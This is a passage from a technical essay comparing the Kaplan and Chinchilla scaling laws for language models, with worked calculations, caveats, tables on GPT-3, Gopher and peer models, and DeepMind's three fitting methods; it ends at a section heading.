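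The 10 per cent rule also broke with the normal practice of training a model until it stopped improving, or nearly so. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with a run stopped at 2 per cent above the converged loss, the efficient run uses a model 2.7 times as large, makes 7.7 times fewer updates and needs 65 per cent less computation. They therefore advised training very large models and stopping well before convergence.

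The advice was also attractive because a laboratory with enough chips could train much larger models in hardly more time. Many chips can share a large batch, whereas steps have to happen one after another. In the fitted curves, the batch size grows with computation as C^0.24 and the number of steps only as C^0.03. With a billion times the computation, a laboratory would use batches about 145 times as large but less than twice as many steps.

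### What the law prescribes at 10^21 FLOPs

In Kaplan and colleagues' summary of the results, the best model size is 1.3 billion × C_min^0.73, with C_min in PF-days. A budget of 10^21 FLOPs is 11.6 PF-days, but that is C, the computation the laboratory actually spends. At the critical batch size, which the team recommended as the best compromise between time and computation, a run spends twice the minimum. So C_min is 5.79 PF-days, and

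N = 1.3 billion × 5.79^0.73 = 1.3 billion × 3.60 = 4.68 billion parameters.

Dividing the full budget by 6N gives 35.6 billion tokens, or 7.6 per parameter.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* effectively skips this conversion. Its version of the Kaplan law uses C in place of C_min and gives 7.7 billion parameters at this budget. The exponent stays the same, but the model is 1.66 times too large at every budget. The OpenAI paper also gives two values for the data constant, 4 × 10^10 tokens at 1 PF-day in one place and 2 × 10^10 in another, and only the smaller agrees with its formula for model size.

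If C_min is half of C, the law gives the following allocations. The last column applies the later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter to the same budget.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.16 billion | 10 billion | 63 | 0.29 billion |
| 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 7.6 | 2.9 billion |
| 10^23 | 135 billion | 123 billion | 0.9 | 29 billion |

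The Kaplan law and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter give the same model size at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, well within the range of OpenAI's own runs. Below that budget, the Kaplan law gives the smaller model. At 10^21 FLOPs its model is 1.6 times as large as the other, which is within the range of sizes that OpenAI expected to need at most 20 per cent more computation. At 10^23 FLOPs it is almost five times as large.

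### Caveats about the training settings

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the learning-rate schedule affected their results by training a model with 3 million parameters under many schedules, including cosine, linear, and faster and slower decays. The final losses differed by no more than chance would explain, and the researchers concluded that the choice of schedule was "mostly irrelevant".

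They said this held only if the learning rate added up to a large enough total over the run and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay to almost nothing. The points that determine the allocation don't meet the decay condition. For example, the law's best model at a C_min of 1 PF-day has 1.3 billion parameters, and with OpenAI's usual batch size it should stop after about 26,000 steps. In a run planned for 250,000 steps, the learning rate at that point is still 98 per cent of its peak. The tests compared schedules over finished runs, so they didn't cover the unfinished runs used to determine the allocation.

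The tests were also too imprecise to settle the matter. Results varied by about 0.05 nats from run to run, so the team needed to average several runs to detect smaller differences, and the differences that determine the best model size are much smaller than that. The tests also used a model with only 3 million parameters, so the results might not hold at 1.5 billion.

The missing decay did not necessarily produce the wrong exponent. The team noticed that letting the learning rate fall to zero tended to lower the loss by a fixed amount near the end of training. If that amount is the same for every model and every length of run, omitting the decay raises all the losses at a given budget equally, and the best model size does not change. Porian and colleagues later found that adding the decay changed the exponent very little and that shortening the warmup changed it more.

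In their appendix on caveats, Kaplan and colleagues warned more directly that a short run may be able to use a higher learning rate than a long one, because training is most likely to become unstable close to convergence. They wrote that they had not tried higher rates for runs that stopped early. They had therefore not tuned the learning rate for the kind of training they recommended, since under their scaling law all runs should stop early.

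The caveat alone is not enough to tell which way the error goes. At a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer steps, so badly tuned short runs make large models look worse than they are. Correcting only for that would favour even larger models. The exponent comes out too high only if bad tuning hurts large models more at small budgets than at large ones. The best models at small budgets then look too small, which makes the line through all the budgets too steep. Checking this would have required tuning short runs at several budgets, though small models would have been enough for a first look.

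The appendices contain other warnings about extrapolation. The team had no theory to explain the laws and were not especially confident in their predictions of the critical batch size outside the range of losses they had measured. They thought they might have failed to tune an important setting. They said their rule for the peak learning rate, 0.003239 − 0.0001395 ln N, breaks down above 10 billion parameters, and it reaches zero at about 12 billion. Yet the allocation law was most useful and consequential for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

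Few of these doubts appear in the main argument. In the abstract, the team recommends training very large models on "a relatively modest amount of data", and the discussion includes the sentence "Big models may be more important than big data."

### A contradiction at larger budgets

Under the Kaplan law, training data grows so slowly with compute that the law eventually conflicts with OpenAI's own law for dataset size, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out.

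L(D) is meant to be the lowest loss any model can reach with D tokens, whatever its size or training time. The loss of a compute-optimal run therefore can't be below L(D) for the amount of text it uses. Under the Kaplan law, D grows as about C^0.27 and L(D) falls as D^−0.095, so this limit falls as roughly C^−0.03. But the team's law for the loss of compute-optimal runs, (3.1 × 10^8/C_min)^0.050, falls faster. Both are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the predicted loss must eventually cross the limit.

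| C_min (PF-days) | Predicted loss of the compute-optimal run | Lowest loss its text allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The prediction in the last row is impossible because it requires a lower loss than L(D) allows for that amount of text. The team estimated that the crossing occurs at about 10,000 PF-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

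They also described the problem in terms of overfitting. To keep overfitting under control, the data D has to grow with model size N as N^0.74. If N grows with compute C as C^0.73, then D has to grow as C^0.54, which is twice the exponent in the Kaplan law. It seemed that a large enough model would overfit even if it saw every piece of text only once.

The exponent of 0.54 is the product of 0.74 and 0.73, so it assumes the Kaplan law. It is not an early version of the exponent of 0.5 that DeepMind later found for data, although the two are close. If N grew as C^0.5, the same rule about overfitting would give D ∝ C^0.37. The 0.54 exponent also cannot be used to divide a compute budget. If N grew as C^0.73 and D as C^0.54, a single pass through the data would take compute proportional to C^1.27, so large budgets would run out before the pass was complete.

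Kaplan and colleagues did not take the contradiction as a reason to move computation from model size to data. They concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. They also conjectured that it had a deeper meaning. Perhaps a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is. (DeepMind's estimate of the floor was 1.69 nats, but the two groups used different text and vocabularies, so the match means little.)

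The conjecture was reasonable given how well the straight lines fitted. But the exponent of 0.73 might already have been wrong at the budgets OpenAI had measured, and the contradiction was consistent with either explanation. A slight error in any of the three trends moves the crossing a long way.

### The same exponent in other media

In October 2020 OpenAI extended the method beyond text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, captioned images, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Each model predicted the next item in a sequence, such as a colour value or a character. The best model size again followed a power law in the compute budget.

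| Medium | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.65 |
| Images in compressed form | 0.64 and 0.70 |
| Images from captions | 0.70 |
| Captions from images | 0.72 |
| Video in compressed form | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 |

The exponent was largely independent of the kind of data, which the team had not expected. They took 0.7 as typical, which implies D ∝ N^0.4, and concluded that data should grow more slowly than model size in every medium. They noted that this went somewhat against conventional wisdom, and warned that they had not yet trained any model in the regime where the compute-optimal dataset is much smaller than the model.

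These results suggested that the Kaplan law was a general property of transformers, though a method with a consistent bias would also have produced similar exponents everywhere. Henighan and colleagues kept much of Kaplan's method. They left embeddings out of N, estimated computation as 6N per token, and used a 3,000-step warmup in every run, followed by a linear decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate. Most runs again lasted at least 250,000 steps, and the team again read the best model sizes off the learning curves.

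The exponents also aren't quite as uniform as they appear. The same pictures gave 0.64, 0.75 and 0.65 at three resolutions, with no trend, which suggests an uncertainty of at least 0.05. More importantly, Henighan and colleagues didn't correct for batch size, because that would have taken extra experiments in each medium, but for language they used the corrected exponent of 0.73 from January. The raw language exponent, 0.88, would have stood out from the rest.

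Differences in training could explain why the uncorrected exponents were lower than 0.88. A batch of 128 images at 8 × 8 pixels is only about 25,000 tokens, a twentieth of the batch for language, so small models wasted less computation. The output layer is also much smaller for pixels, because a colour value has 256 possibilities and OpenAI's text vocabulary has 50,257. It adds only 16,000 parameters to an image model that has about 98,000 by OpenAI's count. Leaving the layer out of the count can therefore explain much less of the high exponent for images than for text.

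Henighan and colleagues also returned to the contradiction between compute and data, using small images. They plotted learning curves against the number of tokens seen and compared them with L(D), the limit for a dataset of that size. The curves of larger models ran closer to the limit. They suggested that larger models learn more from each example the first time they see it, until a single pass extracts nearly all the useful information in the data. After that, a bigger model would help little without more data, and the best balance between model size and data might change. But changing the allocation exponent by 5 per cent moved the projected crossing of the compute and data trends a long way.

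A blog post written when the paper was new, *the scaling inconsistency*, explains the idea by analogy with a quarry. A larger model is like a more efficient machine for extracting stone, and for a while upgrading the machine takes fewer resources than running it for longer. Once the machine extracts almost all the stone in one pass, getting more requires a bigger quarry.

The post goes further than the paper in saying when this would happen. In a graph of language models, the learning curve of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, already ran close to the limit. The post's author expected that laboratories would soon spend less of each increase in computation on model size and more on data, and worried that there might not be enough good text. In the author's view, the Kaplan law had been right for GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3, and its justification failed only with the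 full GPT-3.

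## What laboratories trained in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3 was the first language model trained with enough compute for the choice between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws to make a large difference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described it four months after the Kaplan law appeared. The model has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token).

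By January 2022, papers had described four more dense models with over 100 billion parameters. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) presented a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepMind's Gopher. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) described MT-NLG, a joint model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and *LaMDA* (2022) described Google's model for dialogue.

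### Five models beside the Kaplan law

The table compares each model's parameter and token counts, in billions, with those the Kaplan law gives for the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameters under the Kaplan law | Tokens under the Kaplan law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 312 | 168 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 316 | 169 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 440 | 191 |
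| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 649 | 221 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 171 | 135 |

For GPT-3, 6ND comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 3,646 PF-days. At the critical batch size, C_min is half of that, 1,823 PF-days, which gives a model size of 1.3 billion × 1,823^0.73, or 312 billion parameters. The full 3,646 PF-days would train a model of that size on 168 billion tokens.

All five models are smaller than the optimum the law predicts and were trained on more text. Other ways of doing the calculation widen the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, 14 per cent above 6ND, and with that figure the law gives 485 billion parameters. The table uses 6ND because the OpenAI group fitted the law to it. GPT-3 was trained with batches of 3.2 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the critical size that OpenAI's formula gives at this budget, so C_min is about 80 per cent of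 C and the optimal model has about 440 billion parameters.

The LaMDA row is the least certain. The token counts for LaMDA and MT-NLG come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the LaMDA figure seems low given Google's report that training took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU-v3 chips. If the model saw only 168 billion tokens, each chip averaged 27 trillion useful operations per second, less than a quarter of its peak of about 123 trillion. At half the peak, the run would have processed about 380 billion tokens, which would put LaMDA even further below the size the law recommends.

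*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) interprets the same record differently. It describes the 1.7 tokens per parameter of GPT-3, and the 1.44 of Google's later model PaLM, as close to the optimum under the Kaplan law, and infers that laboratories more or less followed the law. By the calculation above, the optimum for GPT-3 was 0.5 tokens per parameter, so the actual ratio was more than three times as high. "Close" is a fair description of the computation used, though. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for models of the wrong size, GPT-3 needed about 23 per cent more computation to train than an ideal model with the same loss, and MT-NLG only 2 per cent more. Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that a smaller model takes less computation to run after training, so a laboratory that fully believed the law could still have chosen GPT-3's size.

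For GPT-3's training compute, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 is 3.4 times larger than that model and 1.8 times smaller than the one the Kaplan law gives. The laboratories therefore trained smaller models than the Kaplan law gives, but their sizes were much closer to that law than to the Chinchilla rule.

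### Where the 300 billion came from

Brown and colleagues list 300 billion training tokens for each of their eight GPT-3 models but do not derive the figure. It doesn't match the Kaplan law, which gives 136 billion tokens for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and reaches 300 billion only for a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters. It also doesn't match OpenAI's separate rule for avoiding overfitting, which gives about a trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size.

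The law explains why later laboratories saw little need to raise the number of training tokens. MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much computation as GPT-3, but that increase raises the recommended number of tokens by only 31 per cent.

Brown and colleagues write that, based on OpenAI's scaling-law analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Their example is RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, which took about 50 PF-days to train. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train a version of GPT-3 with almost ten times as many parameters. By the 6ND estimate, 50 PF-days is enough to train RoBERTa-Large on about 2 trillion tokens, so GPT-3's 300 billion was already a large reduction by the standards of the time.

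The supply of good text may have mattered too, at least for GPT-3. The raw web crawl held nearly a trillion words, enough to train the largest model without repeating anything, but Brown and colleagues found that unfiltered text was of lower quality. Filtering left 410 billion tokens from the crawl, and they added 89 billion from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. They sampled the better sources more often, so the 300 billion tokens used in training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl. They accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better training data. With the same mixture, a run of a trillion tokens would have covered Wikipedia 11 times and the crawl about one and a half times. A much longer run would have needed either a different mixture or more text.

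DeepMind and Google had no such shortage of text, so something else kept their training runs short. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, which was 12.8 per cent of DeepMind's MassiveText collection, so the whole collection held about 2.3 trillion. LaMDA trained on 168 billion tokens, 6 per cent of the 2.81 trillion in its training set.

AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1 to match GPT-3. Lieber and colleagues call their two models baselines inspired by OpenAI's work, and chose sizes close to those of two GPT-3 models. They partly imitated the mix of GPT-3's training data and took the learning rates and batch sizes from the GPT-3 paper. Following GPT-3 made sense for a company whose customers would compare the two products, but it means that Jurassic-1 hardly reflects an independent judgement about the best allocation of compute. In a post from the time, *New GPT-3 competitor*, one forum user found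 it odd that the model was barely larger than GPT-3, since earlier trends suggested that any successor would have at least ten times as many parameters. According to AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-2 models*, the company trained the next generation on about 1.2 trillion tokens.

DeepMind trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens of the same dataset. Rae and colleagues say this let them isolate the effect of increasing the parameters and the training compute. OpenAI had also used the same number of tokens for all eight sizes of GPT-3, to see how performance depended on model size. A fixed token count is good experimental design for that purpose, but it also meant that nobody needed to optimise the count for each model. OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens, while the Kaplan law would have given it about 9 billion.

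Hardware influenced the models' shapes more visibly than their token counts. OpenAI chose the depth and width of each GPT-3 model to spread the work evenly over its GPUs. Lieber and colleagues started from a theory of the best depth for a given size, which suggested about 80 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. They settled on 76 because the layers had to divide into stages of equal work and the dimensions had to suit the chips. Memory limits, if anything, favoured smaller models. Gopher's parameters and optimiser state needed 2.5 tebibytes, and each processor core had 16 gibibytes, so DeepMind had to split the model across many chips.

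Microsoft and NVIDIA wanted to show that a model as large as MT-NLG could be trained. Their paper introduces it as the largest model of its type and focuses first on the infrastructure and the methods for dividing the work between machines. That aim gave them an obvious reason to favor more parameters over more training tokens, regardless of the scaling laws.

Hoffmann and colleagues later wrote that many large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens because their developers followed Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training setup. Several of these researchers had worked on Gopher, so they were describing their own group's habit. They made this judgement afterwards, though, and their result depended on the habit being wrong. Their explanation still fits the other evidence better than the scaling law alone does. OpenAI chose a token count, the law gave no strong reason to raise it, and other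 laboratories copied it.

### Why comparing the models could not settle the question

Among the four largest models, the number of parameters varies by a factor of three and the number of tokens by only 11 per cent. The token counts are too similar for a comparison of these models to show whether training on twice as much text would have helped a great deal or not at all.

Comparisons with the smaller models in each family don't test how computation should be divided between parameters and text. Some of those models were trained on far more tokens per parameter: GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version had 23, close to the later Chinchilla ratio, and Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter version had 42. But when the number of tokens is fixed, a larger model also uses more computation. Gopher used 39 times as much as the 7.1-billion-parameter model, and beat the best of its smaller relatives on all but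 16 of 152 tasks. This shows, as expected, that a larger model trained with more computation is better. To test the allocation, DeepMind would have had to use the extra computation to train a smaller model on more text.

Each learning curve records the loss at every token count up to 300 billion, which in principle provides the missing variation. But these losses have the same weakness as OpenAI's 2020 data, because DeepMind's learning rate decayed over the whole run.

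GPT-3 also seemed to confirm the scaling laws. Brown and colleagues plotted loss against computation and found little or no departure from the power law over two further orders of magnitude. The laws had forecast the loss well, but this was a weak test of how they divided computation between model size and training data. Loss changes so little near the best model size that models that are all somewhat too large can still follow a smooth trend.

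Models from different laboratories differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data. Jurassic-1 and GPT-3 come closest to a natural experiment, because they have nearly the same number of parameters and were both trained on 300 billion tokens. Jurassic-1's tokens are longer, because its vocabulary has about 256,000 items, including whole phrases, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-3. It uses 28 per cent fewer tokens for the same English text, so its training tokens cover about 1.8 terabytes, compared with 1.3 for GPT-3. Lieber and colleagues found that Jurassic-1 predicted text better than GPT-3 on 16 of 19 collections, but both models averaged 66.7 per cent on question answering and similar tasks. The better predictions might come from the extra text, but they might equally come from the vocabulary, the shallower network or a different mix of sources.

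Gopher and MT-NLG are harder still to compare. On a reading test from Chinese high-school English exams, Gopher scored 71.6 per cent and MT-NLG, with nearly twice the parameters, scored 47.9, but the two groups posed the questions in different formats. A smaller model in the Gopher family, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored only 30.6 on the same test after training on the same text, which Rae and colleagues took as a sign that the data alone could not explain Gopher's result. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, MT-NLG scored 73.0 and Gopher 70.1.

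### Signs that data mattered more

The clearest sign was in an appendix to the Gopher paper, where Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size on logarithmic axes. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lay roughly on a straight line, but Gopher's loss was noticeably above that line on most of the test sets. On the Curation Corpus, a collection of summaries and one of the worst cases, a power law through the 417-million and 7.1-billion-parameter models predicts a perplexity of about 5.5 for Gopher, but the measured value was 7.75 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better).

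Rae and colleagues offered two possible explanations, that Gopher was "under-trained" or that the trend stops being a power law at this scale. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a few months later supports the first. In that formula, limiting the training text to 300 billion tokens adds 0.25 nats to the loss, whatever the model's size. Limited model size adds another 0.48 nats at 417 million parameters, but only 0.05 for Gopher. The curve flattens because adding parameters at that point can barely reduce the loss.

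In December 2021 this was much less obvious, partly because Gopher had a technical problem that could have produced the same symptom. DeepMind stored the model's parameters in a 16-bit number format, and later analysis showed that many updates were too small to register. The team had used random rounding to reduce the problem but later found that this did not restore full performance. The model with 7.1 billion parameters used the same format and stayed near the line, but Gopher's peak learning rate was only a third as high, so it may have lost more of its updates. The team had only one model at Gopher's scale and no money to train it again, so they couldn't use one appendix plot to distinguish between the possible causes.

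Rae and colleagues wrote that going further would require either more energy and computation for larger transformers or more efficient architectures. They did not list training a smaller transformer on more text as an option in that passage, but one of the architectures they mention is a way of using more data. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), by a DeepMind team led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who also worked on Gopher and Chinchilla, describes a model that looks up related passages in a database as it processes a text and uses them in its predictions. The database holds trillions of tokens, about ten times as much text as models typically saw in training. On some datasets the model matched ordinary models with ten times as many parameters, and Rae and colleagues report that a version with 7 billion parameters reached GPT-3's level in language modelling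 with less than a tenth of the training compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues later cited this as a hint that performance may depend more on the amount of data than people had thought. The result is suggestive, but a model that can look up a passage while predicting has an advantage over a model trained on the same passage months earlier. The result could equally mean that storing facts in parameters is inefficient. Borgeaud's team checked whether the gains came from finding test documents in the database, and concluded that only a modest part did. They presented retrieval as an alternative to adding parameters, and did not measure how much an ordinary transformer would gain from longer training.

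## DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments and the Chinchilla test

DeepMind had trained all six Gopher models on the same number of tokens, so comparing them could not show how to divide computation between model size and training text. In March 2022, three months after the Gopher paper, Hoffmann and colleagues published experiments that varied the two separately. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways. They then used their findings to choose the size of Chinchilla, a much larger model than those in the experiments, and compared it with Gopher.

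### The lowest envelope of the training curves

One of the analyses closely resembles OpenAI's method of reading losses off training curves, but it uses four runs of different lengths for each model size instead of one.

1. The team took a range of sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each of them four times. The longest run was 16 times as long as the shortest. In every run, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at the planned end.
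2. They smoothed each loss curve and interpolated between its points, which gave them a loss for every amount of computation up to the end of the run.
3. At 1,500 compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they looked up which run had the lowest loss. They noted its model size and how many tokens it had processed by then.
4. They fitted power laws to those sizes and token counts.

The exponents came out at a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

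This procedure could pick a point from any stage of a run, but all 1,500 winning points came from the last 15 per cent of their runs, when the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to 15 per cent of its peak or less. If half-finished runs were as good as properly planned short ones, some winners should have come from the middle of longer runs. Losses from the middle of a run are therefore too high to be used in place of the losses of short runs.

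### IsoFLOP curves at nine budgets

The second analysis uses only finished runs. The team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each one, up to 16 billion parameters. They matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of its run.

At every budget, final loss plotted against model size formed a clear U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. This method uses the points on the curve's steep sides to help locate the minimum, where the curve is nearly flat. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

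Fitting a parabola assumes that an IsoFLOP curve is symmetric, which it need not be. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic biases in such fits to asymmetric curves and to sets of model sizes that are not centred on the minimum. Asymmetry alone should have little effect on the exponent, because if the loss follows DeepMind's formula, every curve has the same shape apart from its height, and a parabola fitted over the same relative range misplaces each minimum by the same factor. The exponent becomes biased if the tested sizes drift to one side of the minimum as the budget grows.

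### A formula for the loss, and the allocation that follows from it

For the third analysis, the team pooled the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted the sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019, without its wrapper for models that can only guess:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens, once each. Theory offered a rough guide to the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, the size term should fall as N^−0.5, and the data term can fall no faster than D^−0.5. If both terms fell at exactly these rates, a and b would each be 0.5. The measured values of α and β were lower, at 0.34 and 0.28.

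The fit minimises the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It uses a Huber loss, which squares gaps below 0.001 (about 0.1 per cent of the loss) but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, the team ran it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this procedure as widely used and applies it to formulas with more than two inputs.

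The best allocation follows from the formula with some calculus. Since C ≈ 6ND, D equals C/(6N), and only N is left to choose:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. At the minimum, the two changes cancel:

αA·N^(−α−1) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1).

Multiplying both sides by N^(α+1) and collecting the powers of N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β,

and taking the root gives

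N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

So a = β/(α+β). Dividing C/6 by N gives D, which grows with the exponent b = α/(α+β).

The published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 give a = 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, but the paper reports 0.46. The difference comes from rounding α and β. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the more precise values 0.3392 and 0.2849 in comments in the original paper's source files. These give a = 0.2849/0.6241, or 0.456.

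The rounding matters more for the model size. DeepMind put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, G is 1.30, and

N = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565 ≈ 40 billion parameters,

with 2.4 trillion tokens to train on. The two-digit exponents give 32 billion parameters instead.

The condition for the minimum also gives a simple way to check whether a model is the right size. At the best allocation for any budget, the size term makes up a fraction a, or 46 per cent, of the avoidable loss, L − E, and the data term makes up the other 54 per cent. For Gopher, the size term makes up less than a fifth.

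### How well the three estimates agree

The table compares the three analyses. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated each fit 100 times on random samples of 80 per cent of the data, and the bracketed ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results. They also marked the best model size for Gopher's budget under each analysis. The last three columns are based on their projections for models of 1 billion, 10 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

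| Analysis | Exponent a | Best size at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter, 1 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 67 billion | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 63 billion | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 40 billion | 27 | 41 | 94 |

All three results are far from 0.73. They agree less well on how much text a very large model needs. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter fits the envelope and, roughly, the IsoFLOP curves. The fitted formula does not give a constant ratio, and its estimate of the text needed for a trillion-parameter model is more than four times the envelope's.

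The range for the fitted formula is so narrow that it excludes the other two estimates. It can only show how much the result varies from one sample of runs to another. *Chinchilla Scaling* also later found errors in this fit. The spread between methods, from 0.46 to 0.50, is a better guide to the uncertainty.

The three analyses also aren't independent. The fitted formula reuses the runs from the other two. Across all the runs, Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and training length but took most other settings, such as batch size and peak learning rate, from earlier work and rules of thumb. If those rules suited small models better than large ones, or the reverse, all three exponents would shift together. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the method of analysis. It is weaker evidence that the result doesn't depend on the training settings, which had also been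 a weakness in OpenAI's result.

### Checks on the schedule, the data and the rival law

All three analyses assume that a run does best when its learning-rate schedule ends with it. The team tested this in runs of two lengths, using schedules that were the same length as the run or 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 1.25 times as long as the run. With a schedule 1.25 times as long, the learning rate is still at about 19 per cent of its peak when training stops, compared with 55 per cent for a schedule twice as long and 91 per cent for one five times as long. Lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak did slightly better than lowering it to zero, and lowering it to only a fifth was clearly worse.

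To see whether the result depended on the text, the team repeated the IsoFLOP analysis with four budgets on each of two other datasets. Web text from C4, a public collection, gave a = 0.50, and computer code from GitHub gave 0.53. Both values lie within the range for the main IsoFLOP experiment. Code is quite unlike ordinary prose, so the second result is the more informative one, although four points don't fix an exponent very tightly. (Both datasets were also parts of MassiveText, the collection behind the main experiments, and the team used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.)

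The most direct check compared the two laws at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, where the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's envelope. DeepMind trained models with 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The budget allowed about 60 billion training tokens for the smaller model and about 35 billion for the larger one, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

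DeepMind's formula predicts a gap of only about 0.015 nats between these two models. That is less than the 0.02-nat variation between OpenAI's runs with different random starts, so a single pair would be weak evidence on its own. But the result agrees with the loss minima measured at nearby budgets, and the two models differ in little besides size and training length. The comparison tested only the model size that the Kaplan law recommends at one budget, not the law's exponent, because a law with the right exponent could still recommend models that are too large at every budget.

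### The bend in the frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size follows a curve on logarithmic axes, not the straight line that a power law would give. They divided the points on the envelope into thirds by computation and fitted a line to each third. The lines gave different model sizes when extended, and the best size grew more slowly at large budgets than at small ones.

If the bend is real and continues, the exponent falls as budgets grow, and a single line through all the points overestimates the best model size for large budgets. In that case, the exponent of 0.50 is partly an average over the budgets DeepMind tested. The team left the curvature out of their law but acknowledged that even smaller models might be best at large budgets.

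The bend also helps to explain why the fitted formula gives 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget when the other analyses give more than 60 billion. The formula's best sizes lie on a straight line by construction. It fitted the runs below about 10^21 FLOPs less well, and because the Huber loss gives less weight to large errors, many of those runs were effectively treated as outliers. The larger runs, which have a shallower slope, then determined the slope of the line. When the team gave large errors more weight, the formula fitted the small runs more closely but predicted held-out larger runs poorly.

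### DeepMind's diagnosis of the 2020 result

One of two reasons Hoffmann and colleagues gave for OpenAI's different exponent was that OpenAI had used losses from training runs whose learning-rate schedules were planned for about 130 billion tokens.

As budgets grow, the best run uses more of those tokens and its loss is inflated less. Large models therefore look worse than they are, mainly at small budgets, which makes the exponent too large. This fits the Kaplan law's model size at 10^19 FLOPs, which is about half what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives.

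DeepMind's other reason was that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. If the frontier bends, small models sit on its steeper part. DeepMind's appendix lists 50 model sizes, 34 of them above 500 million parameters.

The experiments don't establish either explanation, though both are plausible. The schedule test shows that a badly timed schedule raises the loss, but not how much of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 this accounts for. DeepMind used different schedules and larger models, and also counted the embeddings in both N and C. Separating the effects of these changes required repeating OpenAI's analysis with one change at a time. When other researchers did this on small models, they found that the schedule mattered much less than DeepMind had supposed.

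### Chinchilla against Gopher

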